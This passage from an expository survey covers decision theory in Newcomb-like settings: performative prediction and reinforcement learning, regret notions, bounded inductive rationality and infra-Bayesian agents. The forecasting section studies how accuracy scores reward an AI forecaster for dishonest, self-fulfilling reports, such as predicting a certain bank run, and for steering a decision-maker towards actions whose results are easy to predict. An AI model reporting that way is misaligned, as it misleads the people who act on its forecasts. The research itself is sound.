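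If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so this player cooperates if the noise is at most 0.8 (80% of the time), and the other cooperates if it is at most 0.9 (90% of the time). The first player gains 0.2 from its own defections but loses 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 from the other's. Two thresholds of 1 are therefore a Nash equilibrium, and so are any two equal thresholds between 0 and 1. Always defecting remains an equilibrium.

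The equilibrium includes the response term that ordinary self-play leaves out. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the dispute between CDT and EDT by analysing the people who choose the policies, whose choices causally affect the other policy's behaviour. They prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, similarity can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. With more natural measures, in symmetric games where each player's move adds a fixed amount to each payoff, the best equilibrium gives both players the same reward.

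One experiment tested whether learners can find such equilibria in a dilemma where cooperating is itself a complicated task. Each player's move is a whole function, and how cooperative it is depends on how close it is to one target and how far from another. Mutual cooperation yields −1 and mutual defection −5. Two neural networks took turns improving their policies against each other.

| Training | Runs | Result | Average reward |
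|---|---|---|---|
| From random starting points | 26 | mutual defection in general | −5.26 |
| After pretraining | 28 | partial cooperation in 26 runs | −2.77 |

During pretraining, each network learned to do well both against a copy of itself and against randomly generated opponents. It came to cooperate when the difference between it and its opponent was small, and to defect more as the difference grew. Without pretraining, each network faces an opponent that doesn't respond to similarity, so its best reply is to defect, and neither gains by starting to cooperate. Training that takes the opponent's learning into account could also lead to cooperation, but less reliably.

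After pretraining, the networks cooperated almost fully, but they quickly unlearned part of this cooperation when they trained against each other. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that learning to tell copies from random policies may not prepare a network for an opponent that has trained to exploit it.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) defines an equilibrium for players that treat their own change of strategy as evidence about what similar players will do. A similarity b of 0 gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and a b of 1 describes exact copies. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, two cooperators get 3 each. If b is the chance that the other player makes the same change, a cooperator who switches to defecting expects 5(1 − b) + b = 5 − 4b, which is less than 3 when b exceeds ½. This is the EDT calculation, with similarity in place of a predictor's accuracy. The paper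 also tests language models that are told how similar they are.

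## Models that change the world they are trained on: performative prediction and performative reinforcement learning

A copy of a policy responds at once when the policy changes, while the people who deal with a deployed model usually respond more slowly. If a bank's model predicts that a customer will default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts change which roads drivers take, and recommendations change what people like. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. Companies usually deal with the drift in their data by retraining the model on newer data. The paper analyzes when this repeated retraining converges and how good the resulting model is.

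### Stable and optimal models

Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed source of data, but in performative prediction the data depend on the model in use. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower average loss when each is evaluated on the data it produces. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that the stable model produces. Retraining picks the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced, so it leaves a stable model unchanged.

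A simplified version of one of their examples shows the difference. A model announces a probability p for an event, and the announcement makes the event's true probability 0.5 + 0.2p. The loss is the squared difference between p and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If the first model announces 0.5, the event happens 60% of the time, so the retrained model announces 0.6. The next two models announce 0.62 and 0.624, approaching 0.625, where the forecast matches the event's frequency.

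The optimal forecast is 0.667. The event then happens only 63.3% of the time, so the forecast is more than three percentage points too high, but its average loss is 0.2333, compared with 0.2344 for the stable forecast. Forecasting too high reduces the loss because it makes the event a little more certain and therefore easier to predict.

Performative stability and optimality also apply to policies. A policy is performatively stable if it is the best policy in the environment it brings about. Every strongly ratifiable policy is therefore stable, and a stable policy meets the condition for ratifiability in every state it visits. A policy is performatively optimal if it does best when the environment's response to it is counted, which is the sense of "optimal" used for Newcomb's problem.

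### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues' convergence condition compares how strongly the data respond to the model with how curved the loss is. Let s be the sensitivity of the data, meaning that a change of one unit in the model's parameters moves the data distribution by at most s. Let c be the minimum curvature of the loss, and β the maximum rate at which its slope changes as the parameters or the data change. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

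s < c/β,

and each round then multiplies the distance to that model by at most sβ/c. A strongly curved loss keeps the best model near its old position when the data shift. In the forecasting example, c and β are both 2 and s is 0.2, so the distance shrinks to a fifth each time, from 0.025 to 0.005 to 0.001.

They also show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is missing. For example, suppose a parameter θ between −1 and 1 has the loss yθ, which has no curvature, and deploying θ produces the data y = sθ, with s > 0. If the deployed θ is positive, the loss on the resulting data is lowest at −1, and if it is negative, the loss is lowest at 1. Retraining therefore alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small s is, unless it starts at exactly zero.

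If the loss changes by at most L per unit change in the data, a stable model lies within 2Ls/c of an optimal one. Retraining is thus a reasonable substitute for optimisation when the model has little influence on the data. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reports similar results for several interacting models, and for models trained partly on the output of earlier models, as long as the share of generated data is small enough.

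Retraining can converge even when a model strongly influences what it predicts. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that part of what the model predicts doesn't depend on the model, such as an item's intrinsic quality. He proves that suitably regularised retraining then converges to the direction of this independent part, even if the model's own influence is far larger. The theorem is about where retraining settles, which can be far from the optimum.

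### Retraining in Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus

Suppose a company has deployed an agent that always one-boxes against a policy predictor, with boxes of 5 and 10. It earns 10 per round. Two-boxing would pay 15 in this environment, so retraining produces an agent that always two-boxes. The company expects 15 and gets it until the predictor adjusts, after which the agent earns 5. Retraining again doesn't correct the mistake, because one-boxing now pays nothing, so the agent keeps two-boxing and earning 5.

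In Death in Damascus, repeated retraining never converges. If an agent goes to Damascus 60% of the time, Aleppo is safer, so the retrained agent always goes to Aleppo. Death then always goes there too, and the next agent always goes to Damascus. Based on data from the previous agent, the first retrained agent appears to have a 60% chance of surviving and every later one appears certain to survive, but each earns 0 once Death has adjusted to it.

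Regularisation can stop this cycle. It adds a penalty that keeps the policy from concentrating on one action. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, use a quadratic penalty, which for a single choice between two actions is (λ/2)(p² + (1 − p)²). The best policy for given action values is then

p = ½ + (value of the first action − value of the second)/(2λ),

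cut off at 0 and 1. In Death in Damascus, let p be the probability of going to Damascus. Each retraining multiplies the distance between p and ½ by 10/λ and switches it to the other side. With λ = 20, the distance halves:

| Round of retraining | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Damascus without a penalty | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of Damascus with λ = 20 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
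| Reward with λ = 20, once Death has adjusted | 0 | 3.75 | 4.69 | 4.92 |

The penalty must be strong enough. If λ is below 10, the distance grows until the agent alternates between the two cities again.

Retraining treats the predictor's behaviour as fixed, so in Newcomb's problem two-boxing is always worth 5 more than one-boxing. Regularised retraining therefore settles after one round at p = ½ − 5/(2λ), where p is the probability of one-boxing. With λ = 20, p is 0.375 and the agent earns 6.875. This is more than the 5 it would earn by always two-boxing, but only because the penalty pushes every policy towards even mixing.

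### Guarantees for regularised retraining

Mandal and colleagues extended retraining to environments with many states, in which the deployed policy changes both rewards and transitions. Their penalty applies to the occupancy measure, the discounted number of times the agent is expected to take each action in each state. They assume that rewards and transitions change by at most ε_r and ε_p per unit change in this measure. With S states and a discount factor γ, retraining converges to a stable solution of the penalised problem if

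λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5S ε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴.

This condition requires a λ of nearly two million even for ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of only 0.01, and the penalty then far outweighs the reward. The solution approaches the true optimum as the sensitivities approach zero.

Their experiments suggest that much weaker penalties can be enough for retraining to converge. One agent steered a figure across a grid to a goal, and the other agents could override its moves by majority vote, which slightly reduced their own reward. After each retraining, the others adjusted to the first agent's new policy, and a parameter controlled how abruptly they did so. With λ = 1, retraining failed to converge when they responded very abruptly. With a smoother response, it converged only when λ was large enough, and faster as λ increased. Taking a single gradient step per round also converged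 if the steps were small, but diverged if they were large. When the agent had to estimate the changed environment from sampled runs, more samples brought it closer to the stable solution.

Many practical problems have too many states for such a bound to be useful. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) assumes that rewards and transitions are linear functions of a fixed number of known features, so its guarantee depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. The guarantee also requires that the features distinguish between different occupancy measures and that the transitions are not too sensitive to the deployed policy. Unlike in the earlier theorem, a stronger penalty can't make up for transitions that are too sensitive. The method again converges to a stable policy, and the paper bounds how far this policy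 can be from the optimal one.

All of these guarantees need the environment to respond smoothly. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops this assumption by allowing mixtures of policies. The agent draws one policy at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn. A mixture is globally stable if no fixed policy would earn more on average in the environments that the drawn policies produce.

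In the abrupt version of Death in Damascus, Death goes to whichever city the policy favours, or to Damascus if the policy is even. No single policy is stable there, but a mixture of policies can come close. Suppose the agent uses a policy that chooses the cities equally half the time, and a policy that goes to Damascus with probability 0.49 the other half. Death is then in each city half the time. The agent earns 4.95 on average, while any fixed policy would earn 5 against Death's half-and-half behaviour, so the mixture is within 0.05 of stability. Replacing 0.49 with a probability closer to ½ can make this gap as small as one likes.

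Mandal proves that an algorithm based on Hedge, which raises the probability of actions with higher estimated values, reaches a weaker property called local stability however the environment responds. Local stability weights each state by how often the deployed policy visits it, so a policy can satisfy it even when an alternative would do better by reaching other states. In an example with a chain of states, a mixture is exactly locally stable, yet every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount.

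For global stability, Mandal assumes that transition probabilities stay within a limited range whatever policy the agent deploys, but lets rewards respond in any way. The algorithm then gets close to global stability, but a gap remains that grows with the size of the range. He also proves that some gap is unavoidable for any algorithm that learns only from sampled runs of the policies it deploys.

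Mixed policies do not help in Newcomb's problem. Always two-boxing would earn 5p more than a policy that one-boxes with probability p, so the only stable policy is to always two-box.

### Methods that aim at the optimum

To reach the optimum, a method must include the response term. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) estimates the full gradient with finite differences, which works only if the environment responds to each test policy while that policy is running. The algorithm then uses this estimate to choose the direction in which to move the policy, while keeping every action's probability above a small minimum.

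They assume that rewards and transitions change smoothly with the agent's policy and that every policy visits every state reasonably often. They also add an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for spreading its probability over several actions. If this bonus is strong enough relative to the environment's response, any policy that can't be improved by a small change is the best policy overall. The algorithm reaches it in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. In their experiments, it was better than earlier algorithms at finding the optimal policy.

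The guarantee is for the reward plus the bonus, so a strong bonus can leave the learner with less than the best achievable reward. In the coordination game, a gradient learner can get stuck always choosing b, the worse option. An entropy bonus with weight 1.5 prevents this, and the learner ends up choosing a about 91% of the time, wherever it starts. It then earns about 1.66, which is more than the 1 it would earn by always choosing b but less than the 2 it would earn by always choosing a.

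The same bonus leads to opposite results in Newcomb's problem, depending on whether the method looks for the stable or the optimal policy:

| Weight of the entropy bonus | Stable policy one-boxes | Earns | Optimal policy one-boxes | Earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 5.03 | 99.3% | 9.97 |
| 5 | 26.9% | 6.34 | 73.1% | 8.66 |

*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) calculates the response term instead of measuring it with test policies. Its gradient adds two terms to the ordinary policy gradient, one for the change in rewards and one for the change in transitions. In Newcomb's problem, the reward term is the +10 that REINFORCE leaves out. To compute these terms, the learner needs a differentiable model of how the environment depends on the policy.

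Their main example is a bank whose approval rate gradually changes the average credit score of its applicants. A lending threshold that is best for today's applicants yields a different average return from one that takes this change into account. In tests on standard performative environments, their algorithm earned significantly more reward than two methods designed for stability, including one from Mandal and colleagues.

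The proven guarantee for their algorithm is weaker than its description as converging to optimal policies suggests. For softmax policies, linear rewards and a standard family of transition models, they prove it gets within ε + 1/(1 − γ) of an optimal policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the second term is 10, which is the largest total discounted reward any policy can earn. The evidence that the algorithm gets close to the optimum is therefore mainly experimental.

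| Work | Aims at | Needs | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | stable policy | smooth response, strong penalty | the optimum only as the response vanishes |
| Mandal and Radanović | stable policy | linear structure, limited response | a policy within a bounded distance of the optimum |
| Mandal | stable mixture | nothing for local stability, limited transitions for global | local stability, or global stability up to a gap |
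| Chen and Huang | optimal policy | smooth response, strong entropy bonus | the optimum of reward plus bonus |
| Basu and colleagues | optimal policy | a differentiable model of the response | a neighbourhood of the optimum, possibly a large one |

### Forecasters rewarded for accuracy

The performative optimum is usually what designers want from a deployed policy. It may not be what they want from a forecaster, because the optimal forecast in the first example was wrong by more than three points. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies an expert, human or AI, who reports probabilities and is scored for accuracy. The paper calls a report honest if it matches what the expert believes once the report is out, so the honest reports are exactly the performatively stable ones.

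They also connect the two solutions to decision theory. Suppose the expert believes that the report causes the score but is only correlated with the outcome's probability, as the choice in Newcomb's problem is with the contents of the box. For an expert who follows CDT, only the stable reports are ratifiable, while an expert who follows EDT makes the performatively optimal report. This difference depends on the report not causing the outcome. When readers act on a published forecast, the forecast causes what follows, so a CDT expert would take that effect into account too.

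The result of training depends on what the algorithm holds fixed. Suppose a program announces a forecast, observes the outcome, and adjusts the forecast in the direction that would have improved its score on that outcome. This holds the outcome fixed and leads to the stable forecast, 0.625 in the first example. A program that tries many forecasts and records the average score of each finds the optimal one, 0.667, and so does a policy gradient method that treats each forecast as an action. REINFORCE two-boxes against a policy predictor, but here the event responds to the announced forecast, as an act predictor responds to the chosen action, so the average scores include that response. A search over training settings that keeps the highest-scoring forecaster would also favour the optimal forecast.

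### Why accuracy scores reward influence

A scoring rule is proper if an expert who cannot affect the outcome does best by reporting their true belief. The squared-error rule is proper. If an event has probability q and the expert reports p, the average loss is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The second part measures how wrong the report is. The first part measures how uncertain the event is, and the expert normally cannot change it. An expert whose report affects q can reduce the first part by making the event more certain. In the first example, moving the report from 0.625 to 0.667 reduces the first part by about 0.0022 and increases the second by 0.0011.

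The effect can be much worse than a small exaggeration. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. Three forecasts come true on average, namely 10%, 60% and 90%. Using their formula for how readers respond:

| Forecast of a bank run | Actual probability | Average loss |
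|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Forecasting a bank run with certainty scores best, and that forecast makes a run almost certain. Retraining would instead lead to an honest forecast, which would be 10% if the starting forecast was below 60% and 90% if it was above. An honest forecaster can therefore still cause a bank run, although it wouldn't have chosen its forecast to improve its score.

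Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule makes a dishonest report optimal in some environment, even when there is only one honest forecast and the expert's influence is limited. Under mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the optimal report is almost never honest. In 948 simulated environments with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the optimal report and the true distribution was 0.10.

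When there are only two possible outcomes, for any limit on the expert's influence, some scoring rule keeps the error of the optimal report as small as desired. But such a rule penalizes mistakes very unevenly across the range of forecasts. If the event's probability moves by at most half as much as the forecast, and the rule must keep errors below 0.01, a small mistake near ⅔ is penalized about 360 times as much as the same mistake near ½. An AI trained with this rule might learn to forecast well only in part of the range. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

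Rubi Hudson, one of the four who proved these results, proposed a different remedy in *Joint Scoring Rules* (AAAI 2025). A decision-maker asks an expert what would happen under each available action, then picks the action she prefers. The expert gains by steering her towards actions with predictable results. Suppose treatment A cures 60% of patients and treatment B cures 5%. An honest forecast has an average loss of 0.24 if she picks A and 0.0475 if she picks B. The expert therefore does better by claiming that A never works, because she then picks B and the claim about A is never tested.

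Hudson's solution is to ask two experts and give each its own score minus the other's. If both are honest, each gets zero on average whichever treatment she picks, so neither gains by steering her. If both claim that A never works, one of them can switch to the honest report of 60%. If she then tries A, the honest expert has an average loss of 0.24 and the other 0.60, so the honest one gains 0.36. In a toy environment, training with this kind of competition improved both the forecasts and the decisions.

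The argument is weaker if one expert knows more than the other. An expert with better information about B expects a positive net score whenever the decision-maker picks B, so it again has a reason to steer her toward B. The proposal also addresses influence through a decision-maker's choice between actions, so it doesn't cover the bank-run case, where the public forecast itself moves the depositors and there is no separate choice of action for the experts to forecast.

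## Learners with performance guarantees: regret, inductive rationality and worst-case planning

Designers often want a guarantee that a learner will not get much less reward than it would have with some alternative, such as always taking the same action. The shortfall is the learner's regret. In a Newcomb-like environment, its size depends on whether the comparison accounts for how the environment would have responded to the alternative, so two reasonable definitions of regret can favour opposite choices.

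### Two kinds of regret

In the earlier policy-predictor example with boxes of 5 and 10, an agent that one-boxes with probability p earns 5 + 5p per round. External regret, the ordinary kind, compares this with what the best single action would have earned if the predictor's behaviour had stayed the same. The opaque box was full with probability p, so two-boxing every time would have earned 5 + 10p, and the external regret is 5p. Policy regret accounts for how the predictor would have responded to the alternative. An agent that always one-boxed would have earned 10, so the policy regret is 5(1 − p).

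| Probability of one-boxing, p | Agent earns | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

External regret and policy regret per round always add up to 5, so no learner can keep both below 2.5. A learner whose external regret per round shrinks to zero must two-box in nearly every round, and one whose policy regret per round shrinks to zero must one-box in nearly every round. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low external regret. In Newcomb's problem, low policy regret implies high external regret.

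Many standard algorithms guarantee low external regret. EXP3, for example, keeps its external regret over T rounds below a multiple of √T, even if an opponent sets the rewards after studying the algorithm. External regret favors two-boxing for the same reason CDT does, since it holds fixed how often the box was full. Against a policy predictor, a designer who picks EXP3 for this guarantee has therefore chosen two-boxing before the learner sees any data.

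External regret can also fail to distinguish good learners from bad ones. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a variant in which both actions pay ¼ + p/2, where p is the learner's probability of one-boxing. Every learner has zero external regret, but one that always one-boxes earns ¾ and one that never does earns ¼.

### Guarantees for policy regret

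The term "policy regret" comes from *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012). In its setting, an adversary can base each round's rewards on everything the learner has done so far. External regret then compares the learner with a player who takes different actions while the adversary still responds to the learner's original ones, which is impossible. If some action makes the adversary give the worst possible reward for every action in the next round, a learner that keeps repeating it gets the worst possible reward from then on but has almost no external regret, because the alternatives look just as bad.

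They prove that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adversary. An adversary can choose an action that the learner might take in the first round and, if the learner takes it, give the worst reward in every later round. The learner can then never recover, though a different first action would have avoided the loss. Its external regret is still zero, because its actions after the first round don't affect its reward.

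A guarantee is possible if the adversary remembers only the last m rounds. An ordinary algorithm can get one by repeating each chosen action for a batch of rounds and learning only from the batch's average reward. Suppose a predictor fills the opaque box whenever the agent one-boxed in the previous round. In a batch of ten rounds, one-boxing averages 9 if the last batch was two-boxing and 10 otherwise, while two-boxing averages 6 if the last batch was one-boxing and 5 otherwise. The batch averages therefore favor one-boxing, whereas comparing the actions within single rounds would always put two-boxing ahead by 5. Batching slows learning. An algorithm whose external regret grows like √T gets a policy regret that grows like T^(2/3), so after a million rounds the loss per round is around 0.01 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants.

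Arora and colleagues' adversary reacts to past actions, whereas a policy predictor reads the agent's current probabilities. Batches can help against a policy predictor too. After the first round of a batch, the agent is certain to repeat its action, so a predictor that reads its probabilities afresh each round will predict correctly. Over a batch of ten rounds, one-boxing then averages at least 9 per round and two-boxing at most 6. If the prediction depends only on how often the agent one-boxes in the long run, batches change nothing, and two-boxing still earns 5 more.

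Policy regret also depends on whose policy the predictor models. In one of Arora and colleagues' examples, the adversary runs its own copy of EXP3 and sets the loss for each action to the probability that EXP3 would choose it. With two actions, this is Death in Damascus with Death predicting EXP3. EXP3 ends up choosing each city half the time and survives half the time. A player who always went to Aleppo would almost always survive, because Death's copy of EXP3 would learn from that player's history to avoid Aleppo. EXP3 therefore has high policy regret. If Death instead read the policy of whoever he faced, the player who always went to Aleppo would always die, and EXP3 would have no policy regret.

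### Hypotheses that promise rewards

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer look for a standard of rationality that does not refer to the rewards of actions not taken. They motivate it with a choice between two options. The first gives a reward of ½ for certain. The second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this very problem, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent has an external regret of ½ whichever it picks. An agent that could predict its own choice would face a contradiction, because knowing that it would take the first option makes the second one better. A learner can achieve low regret here by drawing random numbers that the environment cannot predict, but Oesterheld et al. find it implausible that rationality should require this.

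In their theory, an agent faces a sequence of decision problems, each a finite set of options. For each problem, it chooses an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The agent considers a set of hypotheses, for example all programs that run within some time limit. For each problem, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent can test a hypothesis only by taking the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over its tests, of the reward received minus the reward promised.

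An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two requirements:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent keeps testing it, and the hypothesis's record falls without limit.

Newcomb's problem shows how the two requirements work together. Suppose the predictor foresees every act. Following the hypothesis "take one box and expect 10" always earns exactly 10, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero, and the agent may estimate less than 10 only finitely many times. Since the agent's estimates may not exceed its rewards on average, it has to earn an average of 10, which requires one-boxing in nearly every round. Following the hypothesis "take both boxes and expect 15" earns 5 on each test, 10 less than expected. The agent has to keep testing this hypothesis,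 but the tests can become arbitrarily rare. (Dividing the payoffs by 15 would put them between 0 and 1 and change nothing else.)

The agent in this argument never considers what two-boxing would have paid in a round when it one-boxed. Oesterheld and colleagues note that such agents generally choose as EDT recommends in simple Newcomb-like problems, although the theory doesn't require them to maximise any conditional expectation.

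### Why such agents exist

The existence proof uses an auction. Each hypothesis has an account, and in each problem it bids the lower of its promised reward and its account balance. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its own reward estimate. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, such as 1/(n × i²) for the i-th hypothesis in round n.

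The agent's total overestimate equals the money the hypotheses lose, which cannot exceed the allowances they have received. After 10,000 rounds the allowances total about 16, so the average overestimate is at most about 0.0016. A hypothesis that never wins eventually saves enough to bid its full promise, so the agent cannot ignore it forever. In Newcomb's problem with payoffs divided by 15, the two-boxing hypothesis has to bid more than ⅔ to win and gets back only ⅓, so each test loses it more than ⅓. The round number has to grow by a factor of at least 1.4 before the hypothesis has saved enough for another test.

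The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, always recommend a different option and predict the maximum reward for it, and the agent would never test that prediction.

The proof that the agent one-boxes assumes that the agent gets a reward of 10 whenever it one-boxes. This holds for the auction, because a predictor that runs the auction knows which box the agent will take. The assumption can fail if the agent randomises its tests and faces a policy predictor. Suppose that when a one-boxing hypothesis wins the auction, the agent follows it only with probability ¼. The box is then full a quarter of the time, so one-boxing gives an average reward of 2.5. This is 7.5 less than the hypothesis promised, so the agent can reject the hypothesis permanently and keep two-boxing. Such an agent can therefore meet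 both requirements and still two-box.

The promises solve a problem with the law of effect, under which an agent repeats actions that have been rewarded. Comparing whole policies by their average rewards can be unfair. Suppose an agent chooses from a list of numbers and receives the number it picks. If it tries "pick the largest" mostly when every number is below ½, and a worse policy mostly when larger numbers are available, the worse policy may have the higher average reward. Under the theory, "pick the largest" promises the largest number on each list and always delivers it, so the agent cannot reject it. Testing policies at random, as in a drug trial, would also make the comparison fair, but the theory would then depend on private randomness again.

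The theory also applies to facts that an agent lacks the resources to compute. If an option gives a reward of 1 when some distant binary digit of π is 1, an agent that cannot predict such digits learns to value the option at ½ and takes any guaranteed reward above that.

### Two such agents in a game

Learners with vanishing external regret must end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, but two boundedly rational inductive agents may cooperate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents can approach any mixture of outcomes that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed move. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting guarantees a player at least 1 and mutual cooperation gives each player 3, so the agents can approach mutual cooperation.

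In the construction, both agents cooperate in most rounds and always estimate a reward of, say, 2. In occasional rounds, chosen by a shared random draw, one agent tests its hypotheses while the other defects. Testing "defect and expect 5" therefore earns 1 every time, and the hypothesis's record falls without limit. The agent never learns that defecting would have earned 5 in an ordinary round, because it never tests the hypothesis there. The cooperation doesn't depend on retaliation in later rounds, since each agent cares only about its current reward.

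The theorem shows what can happen, but gives no reason to expect cooperation between two agents that were not designed for each other. One player could also average just over 1 while the other averages about 4.3, which is close to the most one-sided outcome the theorem allows. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether agents of this kind converge to more specific solutions, such as Nash equilibria.

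### Decision theories built on logical induction

The auction resembles an earlier method, logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. A logical inductor works like a market in which simple programs trade on statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. An agent could use these prices to predict its reward from each action and take the action with the highest predicted reward.

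*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) explains why this fails. An agent choosing between $5 and $10 takes the $5 if it starts out expecting the $10 to be the worse choice. The traders' bets on what happens if it takes the $10 then never pay out, so nothing corrects the mistake, and the agent may take $5 forever. Forcing it to explore would help, but its predictions would then depend on whether a predictor foresees the exploration, as they do for a learner that averages its rewards. The auction avoids the problem because a hypothesis that promises $10 eventually wins and is tested.

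Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns policy-level choice. An agent that commits to a policy before seeing any observations can do well against predictors, but nobody knows how to define the same kind of commitment for facts the agent learns by computing. In *Embedded Agency* (2020), Demski and Garrabrant discuss related difficulties for agents that reason about themselves. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that logical inductors with pseudorandom exploration could be used to build agents that meet their own two requirements.

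### Planning for the worst case

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesianism aims to guarantee an agent's performance in worlds it cannot fully describe. Bayesian learning works best when one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy explained that an agent cannot fit into its own set of hypotheses, because it needs more computing power than any of them.

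An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, which lets it leave part of the world unspecified. The agent assigns no probabilities to the distributions in the set, and follows the policy whose lowest expected reward across them is highest. If one of its hypotheses is true and its class of hypotheses is learnable, a sufficiently patient agent ends up getting at least the reward that the true hypothesis guarantees.

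An agent that used worst-case planning alone would two-box. If the opaque box may be full or empty whatever the agent does, the worst-case reward is 0 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing. To represent a perfect predictor, Kosoy and Appel add a rule that the agent gets an infinite reward whenever the prediction is wrong. The worst case is then a correct prediction, where the reward is 10 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing. The agent therefore one-boxes, as an EDT agent would if it were certain that the predictor never errs.

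EDT and infra-Bayesian agents act differently in counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An EDT agent that has seen heads refuses, because paying gains it nothing. An infra-Bayesian agent also updates on the coin, but it still counts what its policy would have earned on tails. Paying is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing, so it pays. Kosoy claimed in the AXRP interview that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this kind.

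### The 2026 experiments

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for problems with a single state. Worst-case planning contributed little to its success in Newcomb's problem, because the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. It therefore had only one distribution to consider for each policy, and its worst case was the expected reward. The experiment included no classical learner.

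Aryal and colleagues compared learners on bandit problems. When its hypotheses left nothing unspecified, the infra-Bayesian agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test environments. In the next problem, one arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism may change both probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an expected payoff of at least 0.4 per step. Its expected regret is at most 0.3 per step, which occurs when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. An agent that always pulls the first arm can have an expected regret of 0.5 per step, when the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8. The Bayesian agents were each certain of one extreme case, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second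 arm.

The third problem tests learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the better arm sometimes also gives a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents start with a prior probability that it is. The table shows results for Bayesian agents that always take the action with the highest expected reward.

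| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true. With the wrong prior, it did little better, and its median regret was 595.2.

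The infra-Bayesian agent beat a Bayesian agent whose prior was wrong by a factor of about a hundred, and tied with one whose prior was right. Where most worlds were safe, its regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent. The figures imply that each pull of the trapped arm loses 9.6 on average and each needless pull of the worse arm loses 0.4. A Bayesian agent that knows which arm is better should therefore avoid that arm if it thinks the chance of a trap is above 4%. A moderately cautious prior would have avoided most of the losses in risky worlds, but the experiment did not include one.

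Aryal and colleagues also report that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In the bandit with changing probabilities, for example, if the first arm yields 0.7 and the second 0.4 in every round, the agent keeps choosing the second and loses 0.3 each time, because it does not treat past rewards as evidence about the next one.

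## Bayesian agents in worlds that contain them: AIXI and reflective oracles

Infra-Bayesian agents plan for the worst case because their hypotheses leave part of the world unspecified. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, instead weighs every world that a computer program can simulate. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls it a gold standard for practical general-purpose AI programs.

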